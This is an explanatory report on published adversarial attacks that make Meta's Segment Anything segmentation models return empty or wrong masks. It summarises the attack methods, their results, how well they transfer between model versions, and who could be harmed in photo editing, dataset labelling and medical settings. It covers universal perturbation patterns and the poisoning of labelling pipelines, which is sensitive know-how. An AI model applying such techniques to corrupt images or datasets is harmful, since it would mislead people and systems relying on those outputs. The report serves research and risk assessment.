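# Publishing attacks that disable widely used image segmentation models: harms, defences and disclosure

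## What are segmentation models and adversarial perturbations?

Image segmentation is the task of marking which pixels of an image belong to an object. The set of pixels that a model assigns to the object is its mask. To cut a friend out of a holiday photograph and paste her onto a different background, for example, the mask's boundary has to follow her hair and run between her fingers. An editing program that has the mask can easily delete everything outside it or blur everything inside it. Meta's *New Segment Anything Models Make it Easier to Detect Objects* (2025) announced a demonstration site that works this way. A visitor types a short phrase to cut out all matching objects, or picks a template that pixelates faces and licence plates.

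Segmentation requires more detail than classification, which puts one label on a whole picture ("beach"), or detection, which draws a rectangle round each object. Many earlier segmentation models used a fixed list of categories and could not segment objects that were not on it.

In April 2023 researchers at Meta released the Segment Anything Model, or SAM, which doesn't need a fixed list of object categories. The user supplies a prompt (a point, box or words that tell the model what to segment) and SAM returns a mask of whatever is there, without naming it. *Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes training the model on 11 million images with more than a billion masks, then testing it on 23 datasets not used in training. The researchers also meant SAM to be used as a component of other programs. A detector that draws boxes round cats, for example, can pass its boxes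 to SAM, which turns each one into an outline. When SAM gets an outline wrong, the combined program gets it wrong too.

### From photograph to mask

When the user opens the holiday photograph, SAM first passes it through the image encoder, the largest of its three parts. The encoder is a neural network that converts the picture into an embedding, a grid of numbers summarising what is where. It is the slow part of SAM, but it runs only once per image, before the user clicks on anything. SAM then uses the same embedding for every click, whether on the friend's shirt or elsewhere, so a change to the photograph that spoils the embedding can spoil all the masks computed from it.

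The prompt encoder likewise turns the click into a short list of numbers, which represent where it fell and what kind of prompt it was (a point on the object, a point on the background, or a box). A small network called the mask decoder then combines these numbers with the image embedding. Once the embedding is ready, the prompt encoder and mask decoder together take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so the outline seems to appear as soon as the user clicks.

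The decoder outputs one number for each pixel. *DarkSAM* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2024), an attack paper, states that a pixel counts as part of the object when its value exceeds zero. A pixel in the middle of the shirt might get 6, one in the sand behind it −8, and one on a stray hair 0.3. The distance from zero reflects the model's confidence, but the mask records only which pixels have positive values, so a pixel at −0.1 is left out just as one at −8 is. If every value is below zero, the mask is empty.

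A click on a shirt is ambiguous, because the user may want the shirt or the person wearing it. If SAM could predict only one mask, it would tend to average the two into a mask that fits neither. Mintun and colleagues therefore had it predict three masks for each prompt, usually something like a whole, a part and a smaller part, and estimate how good each one is. SAM can also run without a user. A program lays a regular grid of points over the image, treats each point as a click and keeps the best masks. The attack papers call this "segment everything" mode and often test it alongside single points and boxes.

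### Video, then words

SAM handles still images. Its successor SAM2, introduced in *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024), also handles video. The user clicks on the friend in one frame and the model follows her through the rest. To do this, it keeps a memory bank of features from recent frames and from any frame the user has prompted. Before SAM2 computes a mask for the current frame, a step called memory attention adjusts that frame's embedding using the features in the bank. SAM2 treats a still image as a video of one frame, so the memory is empty and the model behaves much like SAM.

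To handle video, Ravi and colleagues also added an output that predicts whether the object is visible in a frame. SAM was designed on the assumption that every click on an object has a valid mask, but in a video the friend may walk behind a parked van, and the correct output for those frames is no mask.

SAM3, from November 2025, lets a user type a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus", or draw a box round one example, and returns a separate mask for every matching object in the picture (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*). Points and boxes in the older style still work. SAM3 can handle simple phrases such as "red apple", but it needs a language model to break requests that require reasoning about the scene into simpler phrases. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) describes the change from SAM2 to SAM3 as one from spatial interaction to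 semantic inference, and argues that skill in placing clicks and boxes does not carry over directly to the newer model.

A typed phrase may name something that isn't in the picture, so SAM3 needs a way to return nothing. Carion and colleagues split the work in two. One component, the presence token, looks at the image as a whole and estimates the probability that the named thing appears anywhere in it. The model also generates many candidate objects, and each gets its own score for how well it matches, on the assumption that the thing is there. The final score is the product:

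final score = candidate's own score × presence score

If a candidate mask for "person" scores 0.9 and the presence score is 0.95, their product is about 0.86, and a program that keeps every mask above 0.5 keeps this one. If the presence score drops to 0.3, the product falls to 0.27 and the program discards the mask, however accurate its outline. The program also discards every other candidate in the image, because no product can exceed 0.3. This makes the presence score an obvious target for an attack.

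It also makes an empty output ambiguous. If SAM returns an empty mask after a click in the middle of a person, something has plainly gone wrong. But SAM3 should return nothing for "person" when the photograph shows an empty beach, so downstream software cannot tell from the output alone whether the model has failed.

As of October 2026, the current version is SAM3.1. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), published on 27 March, presents it as a drop-in replacement for SAM3 that tracks up to 16 objects in one pass instead of using a separate pass for each. On the hardware Meta tested, this doubled the speed from 16 to 32 frames per second for videos with a moderate number of objects. The announcement does not mention resistance to attack.

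### Scoring a mask

To judge whether an attack works, researchers measure how closely the predicted mask matches the true one, usually with intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of pixels the two masks share divided by the number that lie in at least one of them. For example, if a true mask has 100 pixels, a predicted mask has 80, and they share 60, then together they cover 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, and the IoU is 60/120, or 50 per cent. Averaging over many masks gives the mean IoU (mIoU), which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 100 per cent (a perfect match).

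At 50 per cent IoU, the model in this example has missed 40 of the object's 100 pixels and added 20 that don't belong to it. A cut-out of a person with that many errors would look terrible. But 100 per cent is not a realistic standard, because two human annotators outlining the same object agree at 85 to 91 per cent IoU, according to earlier estimates cited by Mintun and colleagues.

A score after an attack, such as an mIoU of 20 per cent, means little without the score before it. When Mintun and colleagues tested SAM on pictures of people, mIoU was roughly 55 per cent with a single click and about 90 per cent with three. The single-click figure is low mostly because a click on a shirt can mean the shirt or the person, and a perfectly good mask of the shirt scores badly when the reference mask covers the whole person. An attack on single-click prompts therefore starts from a modest baseline.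 The DarkSAM paper reports the fall in mIoU, in percentage points, as an "attack success rate", which is easy to misread as the share of images on which the attack succeeded.

mIoU also doesn't distinguish between a model that marks nothing and one that confidently marks the wrong object. Both score zero, but they are quite different failures for someone relying on the output. Papers on Carion and colleagues' SAM3, which can return a dozen masks or none for one prompt, mostly use average precision and cgF1 instead. Average precision rewards finding all the matching objects without false alarms. cgF1, an official measure for SAM3, combines recognising the concept with locating it.

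### Small changes that make a model fail

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image that makes a model fail. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. The attacker adds a small positive or negative amount to each value, and the perturbation budget caps the size of that amount. With a budget of 10/255, a common choice in attacks on SAM, each value can change by at most 10 in either direction, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 110 to 130. Researchers write this limit as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 10/255, where δ is the perturbation and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest entry.

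Ten steps are about 4 per cent of the full range. The budget limits how much each value can change, but not how many values change. At the resolution used in the DarkSAM experiments, 1024 by 1024 pixels, an image has more than three million colour values, and the attacker may change all of them. The budget is a convenient stand-in for "hard to notice", not a measurement of what people can see. A pattern that is invisible in foliage may still show up faintly on a clear sky.

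The damage a perturbation does depends on the direction in which each pixel value moves, which the attacker has to compute, rather than on the size of the change. Zhou and colleagues adapted a well-known general-purpose method from 2017 to SAM and compared it with DarkSAM under the same limit on perturbation size. On a set of everyday scenes with point prompts, the older method lowered SAM's mIoU by less than 2 percentage points, while DarkSAM lowered it by about 65.

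The most direct way to compute a perturbation is a white-box attack, which uses full access to the target model's weights, the millions of numbers set during training. In training, a computer works out which way to adjust each weight to reduce the model's errors. An attacker can use the same calculation but keep the weights fixed, working out instead which way to shift each pixel's colour values to increase the errors. After each small step, the attacker trims any change that exceeds the budget, then repeats. An attacker without the weights can't run this calculation on the target, and has to either send it images and observe the outputs, or attack another model and hope the perturbation also works on the target.

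Transfer is the success of a perturbation on a model other than the one it was computed on, and it varies a great deal. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Vanish into Thin Air*, ran existing SAM attacks on two video datasets. DarkSAM cut SAM's segmentation performance by 98 per cent relative to its normal level, but SAM2's by only 22 per cent, although nobody had designed SAM2 to resist the attack. But SAM3 and SAM3.1 are more closely related, and Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, found that a perturbation computed on SAM3 also worked on SAM3.1 without further adjustment.

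Many perturbations work on only one image, so the attacker must make a new one for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works when added to many different images. It is harder to find, because it has to work on images the attacker has never seen and, for models like SAM, with prompts the attacker cannot predict. DarkSAM used only 100 images to build each pattern and 2,000 others to test it. Anyone who has the finished pattern can use it with no skill and hardly any computing power, because applying it only means adding one image file to another.

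### Why open weights matter

All of this is a bigger worry because Meta publishes its models' weights instead of keeping the models on its own servers. SAM and SAM2 came out under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows almost any use. To download SAM3 from Meta's *facebook/sam3* page on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, users must log in and share their contact details. The page lists a licence other than the standard ones. Meta's *SAM 3.1* page also requires contact details. This gives Meta a list of names but does not stop anyone who downloads the weights from studying them.

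Open weights mean that a white-box attack is always possible. The attacker doesn't have to break into anything or send queries that a company might notice. DarkSAM and the later attack on SAM2 both assume an adversary who has downloaded the official model and collected some public images. The attacks also need only modest computing power. Wang and colleagues ran all their SAM3 experiments on a single workstation graphics card, which is expensive for a hobbyist but far less hardware than a data centre.

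A developer that releases a model's weights openly cannot recall them. A company that finds a flaw in a model on its own servers can replace it for every customer overnight. Meta can publish a hardened SAM, but it cannot update the copies already on laptops, in research code and inside other companies' products. Those copies keep the old weights until somebody replaces them, and anyone who adapted the model to their own images may have to redo that work first. Open weights also help users, who can run an attack against their own copy, see how badly the model fails, and retrain it without asking Meta's permission.

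In the DarkSAM paper, Zhou and colleagues warn of "significant security risks, particularly in sensitive domains like medical image analysis", and also say where to download the code. Critics of publication argue that this gives a working tool to people who could not have built it, and that nobody can withdraw the software it attacks. Supporters reply that anyone with the weights could have found the flaw anyway, and that people who depend on these models are worse off not knowing about it.

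## How do attacks make these models segment nothing, and how well do they work?

To get an empty mask, an attacker has to push SAM's output value below zero for every pixel of the object. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Attack-SAM*, about a month after SAM's release. They chose a point on a photograph and computed a perturbation that removed the mask SAM would have returned for a click there.

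The attack pushes each pixel's value towards −10, which is roughly where SAM puts background pixels anyway. The penalty is the square of the value's distance from −10, so the pixels SAM includes in the mask with the most confidence get the hardest push. A pixel already below −10 carries no penalty, because SAM already leaves it out and pulling it back up would waste effort. With a budget of 8/255 and ten steps, the overlap between the masks before and after the attack fell to about 5 per cent with this exemption and 16 per cent without it. A single large step reduced the overlap only to 48 per cent.

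These percentages compare SAM's mask with the mask it produced before the attack, so an unattacked image scores 100. Other groups compare SAM's mask with reference outlines from a dataset, and on that measure SAM may score only 60 or 70 without an attack.

### One photograph at a time

Attack-SAM works best when the attacker knows where the user will click. When Zhang and colleagues clicked somewhere else on an attacked image, the average overlap was still 42 per cent. When they computed the perturbation against 100 clicks at once, the overlap at a new point fell to 12 per cent, and with 400 clicks it fell to 10 per cent. They could also make SAM return a mask of almost any shape they chose, rather than an empty one.

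Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, left the clicks out altogether. They attacked the embedding, which SAM reuses for every prompt. Writing φ(x) for the embedding of image x and δ for the perturbation, they looked for the δ within the budget that makes this distance as large as possible:

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖²

The formula doesn't include a mask or a prompt, so the same perturbation should work whatever the user asks for. The test covered 589 objects in 100 images from ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes with detailed annotations. With single clicks, SAM's mIoU fell from 59.86 to 16.71 per cent when each colour value could change by at most 1/255, a single step that is far too small to see, and to 7.33 per cent when the limit was 8/255. Extra clicks generally didn't restore the right mask.

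In exchange for this generality, the attacker gives up control over the masks the model produces. With box prompts, some masks were nearly empty, while others covered everything in the box except the object. The attack also failed to erase the mask completely when the box covered the whole image.

An attacker may instead want to hide one object and leave the rest of the picture alone. In Shen, Li and Wang's *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024), the attacker draws a rectangle round the object. The method then attacks a regular grid of points inside the rectangle, which makes SAM fail wherever the user clicks in it. On the smallest SAM, with a budget of 8/255, overlap with the original mask fell to 1.52 per cent.

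SAM comes in three sizes, and the attacker may not know which one the victim runs. When Shen and colleagues computed perturbations on the smallest SAM and used them on the largest, the overlap was still 40.75 per cent. They then randomly strengthened and weakened different frequencies in the image (its coarse shapes and fine details) at every step of the calculation. Models rely on different frequencies, so this roughly imitates attacking several models at once. The overlap on the largest SAM dropped to 9.34 per cent.

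### One pattern for many photographs

All the attacks described so far need a fresh calculation for every image. Croce and Hein also tried a universal version, which maximises the same distance summed over 100 training images. On new ADE20K images it had almost no effect at 1/255, leaving mIoU at 58.98 per cent, but it reduced mIoU to 20.08 per cent at 4/255 and 11.24 per cent at 8/255. The per-image attack achieved about the same result as that last figure at 2/255, so in this test the universal attack needed a perturbation four times as strong.

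Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SAM Meets UAP*, examined why a universal pattern is so hard to find. When they extended Attack-SAM's method to a changing set of training images with a budget of 10/255, the overlap with the original masks only fell to 59.50 per cent, compared with 86.97 per cent for random noise of the same size. They argue that each new photograph changes the calculation's target, so successive steps alter the pattern in different directions.

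One attack treated the added pattern as a picture in its own right. It adjusted the pattern until the encoder responded to it in much the same way with or without a photograph added, and differently from how it responded to ordinary photographs. In effect, the encoder responded to the pattern instead of the photograph beneath it. This brought the overlap down to 15.01 per cent. But the masks shrank when SAM was prompted with clicks and grew when it was prompted with boxes, so a low overlap does not always mean that SAM marked nothing.

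DarkSAM (2024) returned to attacking the mask values directly. The group behind it, led by Ziqi Zhou, later produced UAP-SAM2 and AdvPCS, both discussed below. Zhou and colleagues couldn't know what users would click on, so they chose what to attack by giving SAM ten random prompts for each training image and merging the resulting masks into one map of everything worth segmenting.

They then pushed the values on the objects below zero and the values on the background above it. In the holiday photograph, DarkSAM would try to make the values on the friend's shirt negative and those on the sand positive. Complete success would therefore produce an inverted mask, not an empty one. Zhou and colleagues still raised the background values because they reasoned that if SAM treated the background as a meaningful object, the real object would be even harder for it to pick out. The mIoU scores don't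 distinguish inverted masks from empty ones, but the example masks in the paper are almost entirely dark.

DarkSAM also targets texture, because earlier research had suggested that SAM relies on it more than on shape. Zhou and colleagues used a wavelet transform, a standard way to split an image into coarse and fine components. They optimised the pattern to alter the fine component (fabric weave, leaves, hair) while penalising changes to the coarse one (outlines and broad areas of colour). This puts more of the permitted change into the detail that SAM seems to depend on. It also helped the pattern work on kinds of images that were not used to compute it.

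The table shows SAM's mIoU, in per cent, on two of the four test sets. The patterns were computed from 100 images with a budget of 10/255 and tested on 2,000 others. MS-COCO is another collection of everyday photographs, Cityscapes contains only street scenes, and SA-1B is the dataset Meta used to train SAM.

| Source of the 100 images | ADE20K, points | ADE20K, boxes | MS-COCO, points | MS-COCO, boxes |
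|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.39 | 74.59 | 62.79 | 79.00 |
| ADE20K | 0.43 | 4.87 | 3.21 | 10.74 |
| Cityscapes | 10.54 | 17.39 | 22.23 | 26.43 |
| SA-1B | 0.24 | 16.81 | 0.91 | 27.38 |

With click prompts and varied source images, this is nearly total failure on the measure. Among the click patterns, the one from Cityscapes was the weakest on every test set except Cityscapes itself, where it cut mIoU to 0.07 per cent. Zhou and colleagues attribute this weakness to the narrow range of Cityscapes images. SAM resisted the attacks better with boxes than with clicks, presumably because a box gives both the object's location and its size.

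The table also slightly overstates how well DarkSAM works, because the team tested each pattern with the same kind of prompt they had used to compute it. When they computed patterns with clicks and tested them with boxes, mIoU on MS-COCO fell by an average of only 22 points, compared with 46 when they computed with boxes and tested with clicks. An attacker who doesn't know how people will prompt the model would do better to compute the pattern with boxes.

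The main results are for the smallest SAM. On the middle size, DarkSAM lowered mIoU by 24 to 49 points with clicks and 44 to 67 points with boxes, depending on the images. A 24-point loss is serious, but far less than would be needed to make the model segment nothing. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sizes to the larger model's more complex architecture.

DarkSAM's lead also depends on which attacks it is compared with. Zhou and colleagues adapted five older attacks to the universal setting, and none lowered mIoU by more than about 13 points. They cite the universal attacks of Croce and Hein and of Han and colleagues as concurrent work but leave them out of the comparison. Croce and Hein had reduced the largest SAM's score on ADE20K from about 60 to 11 per cent with a smaller budget. DarkSAM is probably still the stronger attack, but its lead is much smaller than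 the paper's comparison suggests.

### SAM2 and its memory

DarkSAM did far less damage to SAM2 than to SAM, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to two features of SAM2. It stores the prompt from the first frame and keeps using it, whereas SAM needs a prompt with every frame. It also uses its memory of earlier frames.

To check this, they first computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the opening frame of a video and added it to all the later frames. SAM2 still segmented reasonably well, even with a budget of 32/255, three times the usual one. Next they perturbed a single frame in the middle of a video. The mask for that frame mostly survived because SAM2's memory of the clean frames before it compensated. When they perturbed the earlier frames as well, corrupting the memory, the mask got noticeably worse.

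UAP-SAM2 therefore attacks both the current frame and the memory. Like DarkSAM, it pushes object pixels towards the background, and like Croce and Hein's attack, it moves each frame's embedding away from the clean version. It also makes the embeddings of consecutive attacked frames as different as possible, so that SAM2's memory no longer matches the current frame. To avoid depending on any one prompt, UAP-SAM2 divides each frame into regions and places a random prompt in each when calculating the attack.

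The attack works, but less well than DarkSAM did on SAM. Zhou and colleagues tested it on two small versions of SAM2 and one small version of its update, SAM2.1. These models averaged more than 76 per cent mIoU on clean images and video. With the universal pattern, the averages for each model and prompt type fell to between 34 and 49 per cent on video and between 35 and 53 per cent on still images. These averages don't show whether SAM2 missed some objects completely and kept others or outlined all of them badly, but "segment nothing" is inaccurate in either case.

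UAP-SAM2 wasn't always the best attack, either. On video it beat all seven older methods that the team recomputed for SAM2, but on one of the still-image sets with box prompts it left mIoU at 61.63 per cent, while Shen and colleagues' region attack lowered it to 53.57.

### SAM3 and the presence score

SAM3 added a new target for attacks, a presence score that multiplies every candidate's own score. If an attack lowers the presence score from 0.95 to 0.1, a "person" candidate with its own score of 0.9 sees its final score drop from 0.855 to 0.09. That is well below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the model discards this candidate and every other person in the photograph, even if the attack leaves their outlines unchanged.

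Two attacks on SAM3 appeared in August and September 2026. In the earlier one, Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), Wang and colleagues computed a universal pattern from photographs paired with phrases describing things in them. The pattern lowers the product of the two scores. In case SAM3 still keeps a candidate, the pattern also shrinks the mask and moves it away from the object. It also distorts the image features that SAM3 uses for every phrase.

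On five datasets, with 100 test images from each, UCD cut the average precision of SAM3's masks from 59.43 to 18.73 per cent with a budget of 8/255. At 16/255, average precision fell to 5.81 per cent. Halving the budget to 4/255 makes the pattern less visible, but the attack then had hardly any effect, leaving average precision at 56.73 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also tried lowering only the presence score, but this barely worked, leaving average precision at 57.34. Lowering only the candidates' own scores was more effective, leaving it at 37.45, but still far less effective than attacking the product of the two. The paper doesn't explain why, and the result is surprising given how strongly the presence score affects the output. Of the four parts of the attack, distorting the image features contributed most. Croce and Hein had found the same weak point in the original SAM.

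The pattern can work even when it is calculated with the wrong words. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the phrases so that most photographs had the wrong descriptions, the pattern still brought average precision down to 27.71. Using a grid of points instead of phrases gave similar results.

AdvPCS, the September attack, covers clicks and boxes as well as words, and video as well as still images. In *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed that a pattern that defeats an easy prompt may fail on a harder one. So for each training image, they had a language model paraphrase the text prompt and kept the version that gave SAM3 the most confidence. They did the same with clicks in different places and boxes of different sizes. They then calculated the pattern against these hardest prompts, so that it lowers both the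 presence score and the candidates' own scores, and disrupts the video memory much as UAP-SAM2 does.

AdvPCS cut SAM3's mIoU from 68.48 per cent to 0.00 with text prompts on video from SA-CO, a dataset released with SAM3. This is the most complete failure reported in these papers, but the setting favoured the attacker because the team also used SA-CO images to compute the pattern. The team tested text prompts only on SA-CO.

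SAM3 was much harder to attack on video when it was prompted with boxes. Its mIoU fell from 88.14 to 41.13 per cent on DAVIS, a set of short clips with precise outlines, and from 88.28 to 39.62 on a larger set of YouTube videos. SAM3.1's mIoU fell less on DAVIS, from 88.90 to 61.14. On still frames from the same two datasets, SAM3's mIoU fell to about 4 per cent even with boxes. So boxes seem to help mainly in combination with SAM3's frame-to-frame tracking, which it inherited from SAM2.

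That tracking can also carry an attack's effect into later frames. Wang and colleagues added their still-image pattern to only the first frame of 15-frame clips, and average precision on the 14 clean frames that followed fell by 4 points. When they attacked the first 14 frames, average precision on the last fell by about 10 points. The model's corrupted memory continues to affect segmentation after the perturbation ends, although the effect is modest compared with attacking the frame itself.

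### How long does an attack stay useful?

An attack does not become less effective over time against the weights it was designed for. A DarkSAM pattern from 2024 will work as well today on an unmodified copy of the SAM version it was designed for, though the model that new users download changes.

Someone attacking a newer model can reuse an old pattern or, with more skill and computing power, rerun the published method on the new weights. The limited evidence on reuse suggests that its success depends mostly on how much the model has changed. When Wang and colleagues added their SAM3 pattern to images for SAM3.1, average precision fell from 45.75 to 13.66 per cent, a slightly larger proportional drop than on SAM3. But SAM3.1 handles text in the same way as SAM3 and has the same presence score, so this result is weak evidence of how well a pattern would work after a redesign like the one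 between SAM2 and SAM3.

Both SAM3 teams tested recomputation for that redesign by adapting older methods to make new universal patterns for SAM3. The table shows SAM3's remaining performance after each attack, in per cent. The middle column comes from the UCD paper and the two on the right from the AdvPCS paper.

| Attack, recomputed for SAM3 | Average precision, images | mIoU, video | mIoU, images |
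|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.43 | 77.74 | 81.65 |
| DarkSAM | 59.52 | 73.67 | 74.30 |
| Region attack | 58.46 | 40.02 | 23.01 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 56.82 | 29.83 | 11.58 |
| The paper's own attack | 18.73 | 18.33 | 2.49 |

Both teams found that DarkSAM's method now has little effect. In the UCD test, SAM3 did very slightly better with the pattern than without it. The AdvPCS team, which includes people who invented DarkSAM, lowered scores by only a few points with it. Since a pattern computed specifically for SAM3 does so little, an older one computed for SAM would presumably do no better.

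UAP-SAM2 performed very differently in the two papers. It had almost no effect in the UCD test, but it was the second-best attack in the AdvPCS test, where it reduced mIoU to 1.18 per cent with text prompts on SA-CO video. The budget may explain part of the difference, since one paper used 8/255 and the other 10/255. UCD's results show that a universal attack can go from ineffective to effective over a fairly small range of budgets, but a difference of 2/255 seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

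The difference in effort is much larger. Wang and colleagues allowed each attack 100 images and two updates per image, or 200 updates in all. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 rounds over 1,500 frames, or 22,500 passes over single frames. While designing UAP-SAM2, they found that it kept improving until about the tenth round, so one round on a small set of images would have stopped it too early.

The papers also use different measures, so the numbers in the columns can't be compared directly. But that doesn't explain the disagreement. Average precision is stricter about outlines than mIoU and should be more sensitive to damaged masks, yet Wang and colleagues saw hardly any damage using average precision.

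The difference in effort is therefore the most likely cause. The two papers' results for the region attack differ in the same way, which suggests that the conditions differed and not merely that one team had a poor copy of UAP-SAM2. Still, the AdvPCS team had the advantage of adapting a method that some of its members had invented, and neither paper varies the effort given to a rival attack. Wang and colleagues treated every attack equally, but under a tight limit this favours the attack its designers tuned for that limit. The test that allows more effort is the better guide to the danger from an old method, because a real attacker can leave a computer running overnight.

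One older method, GRAT, did well even under the tight limit. Song Xia and colleagues designed it in 2024 to transfer from SAM to downstream models that others had adapted from it. When Wang and colleagues recomputed GRAT, it cut SAM3's average precision to 21.76 per cent. UCD, an attack built for SAM3 two years later, cut it only 3 points further. SAM3 resisted DarkSAM but not GRAT or, given enough computing time, UAP-SAM2, so a new architecture doesn't reliably make older published attacks obsolete.

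Adapted models matter because many people run versions of SAM modified for speed or a special purpose. Shen and colleagues took perturbations computed on the smallest SAM and reused them on eight such variants. With the smallest size of HQ-SAM, a variant that refines SAM's outlines, overlap with the original mask fell to 2.61 per cent. It fell to 29.50 per cent with the largest size and 57.01 per cent with MobileSAM, a lightweight version for phones. A larger perturbation budget didn't always do more damage, and on MobileSAM 4/255 did more than 16/255.

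The results for the two EfficientSAM models in the same test are weak evidence that the attack transfers. Their overlaps were very low, at about 8 and 12 per cent, but the scores were almost the same at 2/255 as at 16/255, which is eight times the strength. Something other than the perturbation may be keeping them down.

Retraining only part of a model may not help much either. In one defence test, Wang and colleagues retrained the last stages of SAM3 but left the image encoder unchanged, and the original UCD pattern still cut average precision to about 21 per cent. This is consistent with the encoder being the main weak point, and many adapted models keep it.

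Shen and colleagues also tried their perturbations on Meta's public SAM demonstration site. They uploaded a few hand-picked images and checked the masks by eye, so there is no success rate. Some clicks inside the target region produced the failure and others didn't. The attack worked less well on the site than on the downloaded models, and they suspected that the site processed images before segmenting them or had some countermeasure.

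## Who would be harmed if a deployed model returned nothing?

A low mIoU in an attack paper means the attack damaged the masks, but whether that harms anyone depends on who relies on them and for what.

### Where people use SAM

The best-documented uses are Meta's own, mostly consumer features. When Meta released SAM3 in November 2025, it promised effects for Edits, its video-making app, that creators could apply to one person or object in a clip. It also promised new tools for Vibes, part of the Meta AI app. Meta's product page listed both as "coming soon", but the demonstration site was already open to everyone.

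The same release included View in Room, a Facebook Marketplace feature that shows shoppers how a lamp or table would look in their home. Social Media Today reported that Meta was still testing it with selected users. According to Meta, View in Room runs on SAM 3D, a separate model that builds a three-dimensional object from a single photograph. None of the attacks described earlier targets SAM 3D.

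SAM3 also helps people label images. Meta announced a partnership with Roboflow, a platform where developers outline objects in their own pictures and fine-tune SAM3 on them. Scientists also need labelled footage. Weights & Biases' *Meta Launches SAM 3 and SAM 3D* mentions SA-FARI, a wildlife project with annotated video of more than 100 species, and FathomNet, which uses the technology to outline objects in underwater footage.

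The attack papers mostly cite research as evidence that SAM models are used in medicine and driving. In the AdvPCS paper, Zhou and colleagues describe the models as "widely adopted" in medical image analysis and autonomous driving, citing four research papers. These include one that fine-tunes SAM for driving and another that compares SAM2 with SAM on medical images. The four papers don't establish whether any hospital or carmaker relies on SAM. A company can download the weights and build them into a product without announcing it, so users are hard to count.

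### Five conditions for harm

For an empty mask to hurt someone, five things have to go the attacker's way:

1. The attacker can change the image before the model receives it.
2. The perturbation survives whatever happens to the image on the way, such as resizing, compression or passing through a camera.
3. The victim's model is similar enough to the one the attacker used to compute the perturbation.
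4. Nobody notices that the mask is empty.
5. A person or a program acts on the result.

It is more useful to take a particular use of SAM and ask which of these five conditions fails, and how reliably, than to give each a probability and multiply. If each condition held half the time, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 3 per cent of cases. That figure would apply to victims picked at random, but an attacker will look for a target where all five hold.

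The published experiments mostly give the attacker the first three. In the DarkSAM tests, Zhou and colleagues resized every image before adding a pattern of matching size, so they didn't test whether the pattern survives when a larger photograph is shrunk. (An attacker could avoid this problem by shrinking the photograph first.) The AdvPCS team did damage the attacked images, using digital spatter and changes in colour saturation. SAM3's mIoU on those images stayed below 15 per cent at every level of damage, while the same damage to clean images lowered it from about 70 to 40 per cent. This suggests that the pattern is fairly sturdy, although neither kind of damage is much like the compression a website applies to an upload.

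Shen and colleagues informally tried the attack on Meta's public demonstration site, where it only partly worked. That trial is the closest thing to a test of the second and third conditions together.

### A photo editor

Suppose the friend in the holiday photograph adds a perturbation to it and posts it online, and someone else downloads it to cut her out. She controls the pixels, so the first condition holds. The attack could still fail if the website compresses the file, or if the editing app resizes it or runs a modified SAM. If the attack works, the user clicks on her shirt and the app selects nothing.

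If the model returns nothing when someone tries to select a shirt in an interactive image editor, he notices at once because he is looking at the shirt. He can click again, draw a box, trace the outline by hand or use another picture, and he loses a few minutes. Even an attack that works perfectly on the model almost never causes more harm than this in an interactive editor.

Blurring faces is riskier, because a user with a long video may not check every frame before publishing it, and a few unblurred frames could identify a witness. But it's hard to see who would mount this attack, because anyone who can alter the footage before the blurring already has the unblurred faces. They would gain only if they wanted somebody else to publish them. The model's ordinary mistakes seem more likely than an attack to cause this harm.

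### A labelling pipeline

A company training its own image model needs many pictures with the objects outlined, and may use SAM to draw the outlines. If it collects the pictures from the web, an attacker can get perturbed images into the collection by posting them online. A universal pattern suits this attack well. Compression may weaken the pattern, but a labelling service that handles all kinds of objects has good reason to run Meta's weights unmodified, which helps the attacker.

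Whether anyone notices depends on how the company checks its labels. If an annotator approves each mask, they only have a little extra drawing to do when one is empty. Meta combined AI suggestions with human and machine verification to produce SAM3's training data, according to The Decoder's *Meta's SAM 3 segmentation model blurs the boundary between language and vision*. But SAM automatically generated the 1.1 billion masks in the earlier SA-1B dataset, too many for people to check each one.

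Text prompts make the problem worse. When a program asks SAM3 for "yellow school bus" in every picture, most results should be empty, so an empty result doesn't look like a failure. The program labels the attacked photograph of a bus "no bus", and the new model then trains on that false label.

A few wrong labels do little damage, so the attacker needs to cause many or choose them well. If 500 perturbed photographs of buses end up in a collection of 100,000 images, only half a per cent of the labels are wrong. But if the collection has just 1,000 pictures of buses, half of them now have no bus labelled. The company would then have a model that is poor at finding buses, and so would its customers, even though they never used SAM. This could happen if the company skips human checks and the attacker has some reason to target buses.

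### A medical tool

Suppose a hospital uses an adapted SAM to outline tumours. Each scan goes from the scanner to an archive and then to the model, and an attacker has to alter it somewhere on that route. Someone with that much access to the hospital's network can already delete scans, swap two patients' files or lock the archive and demand a ransom. A perturbation is worth the extra trouble only if the scan has to look normal to a doctor while the software fails, which is a narrow but possible aim.

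The first condition is easier to meet when the images come from outside. A patient who photographs a mole for a diagnostic app controls the pixels but doesn't want to fool the app. A clinic that pads its bills wants the software to find disease. An applicant for life insurance who submits his own images does have a motive to produce an empty mask, and the insurer bears the loss.

A medical developer would probably retrain SAM3 on scans, because The Decoder reports that Meta says the model struggles with specialist terms such as those in medical imaging. An attack pattern made for the released model would then be less certain to work, though it may still succeed if the developer leaves the image encoder unchanged.

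If a doctor clicks on a tumour she can see and gets no outline, she knows the tool has failed, as the user of the photo editor did. The danger comes from tools that read scans before any doctor does.

### When an empty mask goes unnoticed

Anyone who knows the object is there will notice an empty mask, but they will often miss a slightly wrong one. If a tumour still covers 100 pixels, as it did on last month's scan, but the mask marks only 75, the doctor may conclude that the treatment is working. An empty mask would suggest that the tumour had vanished in a month, and she would surely look at the scan herself.

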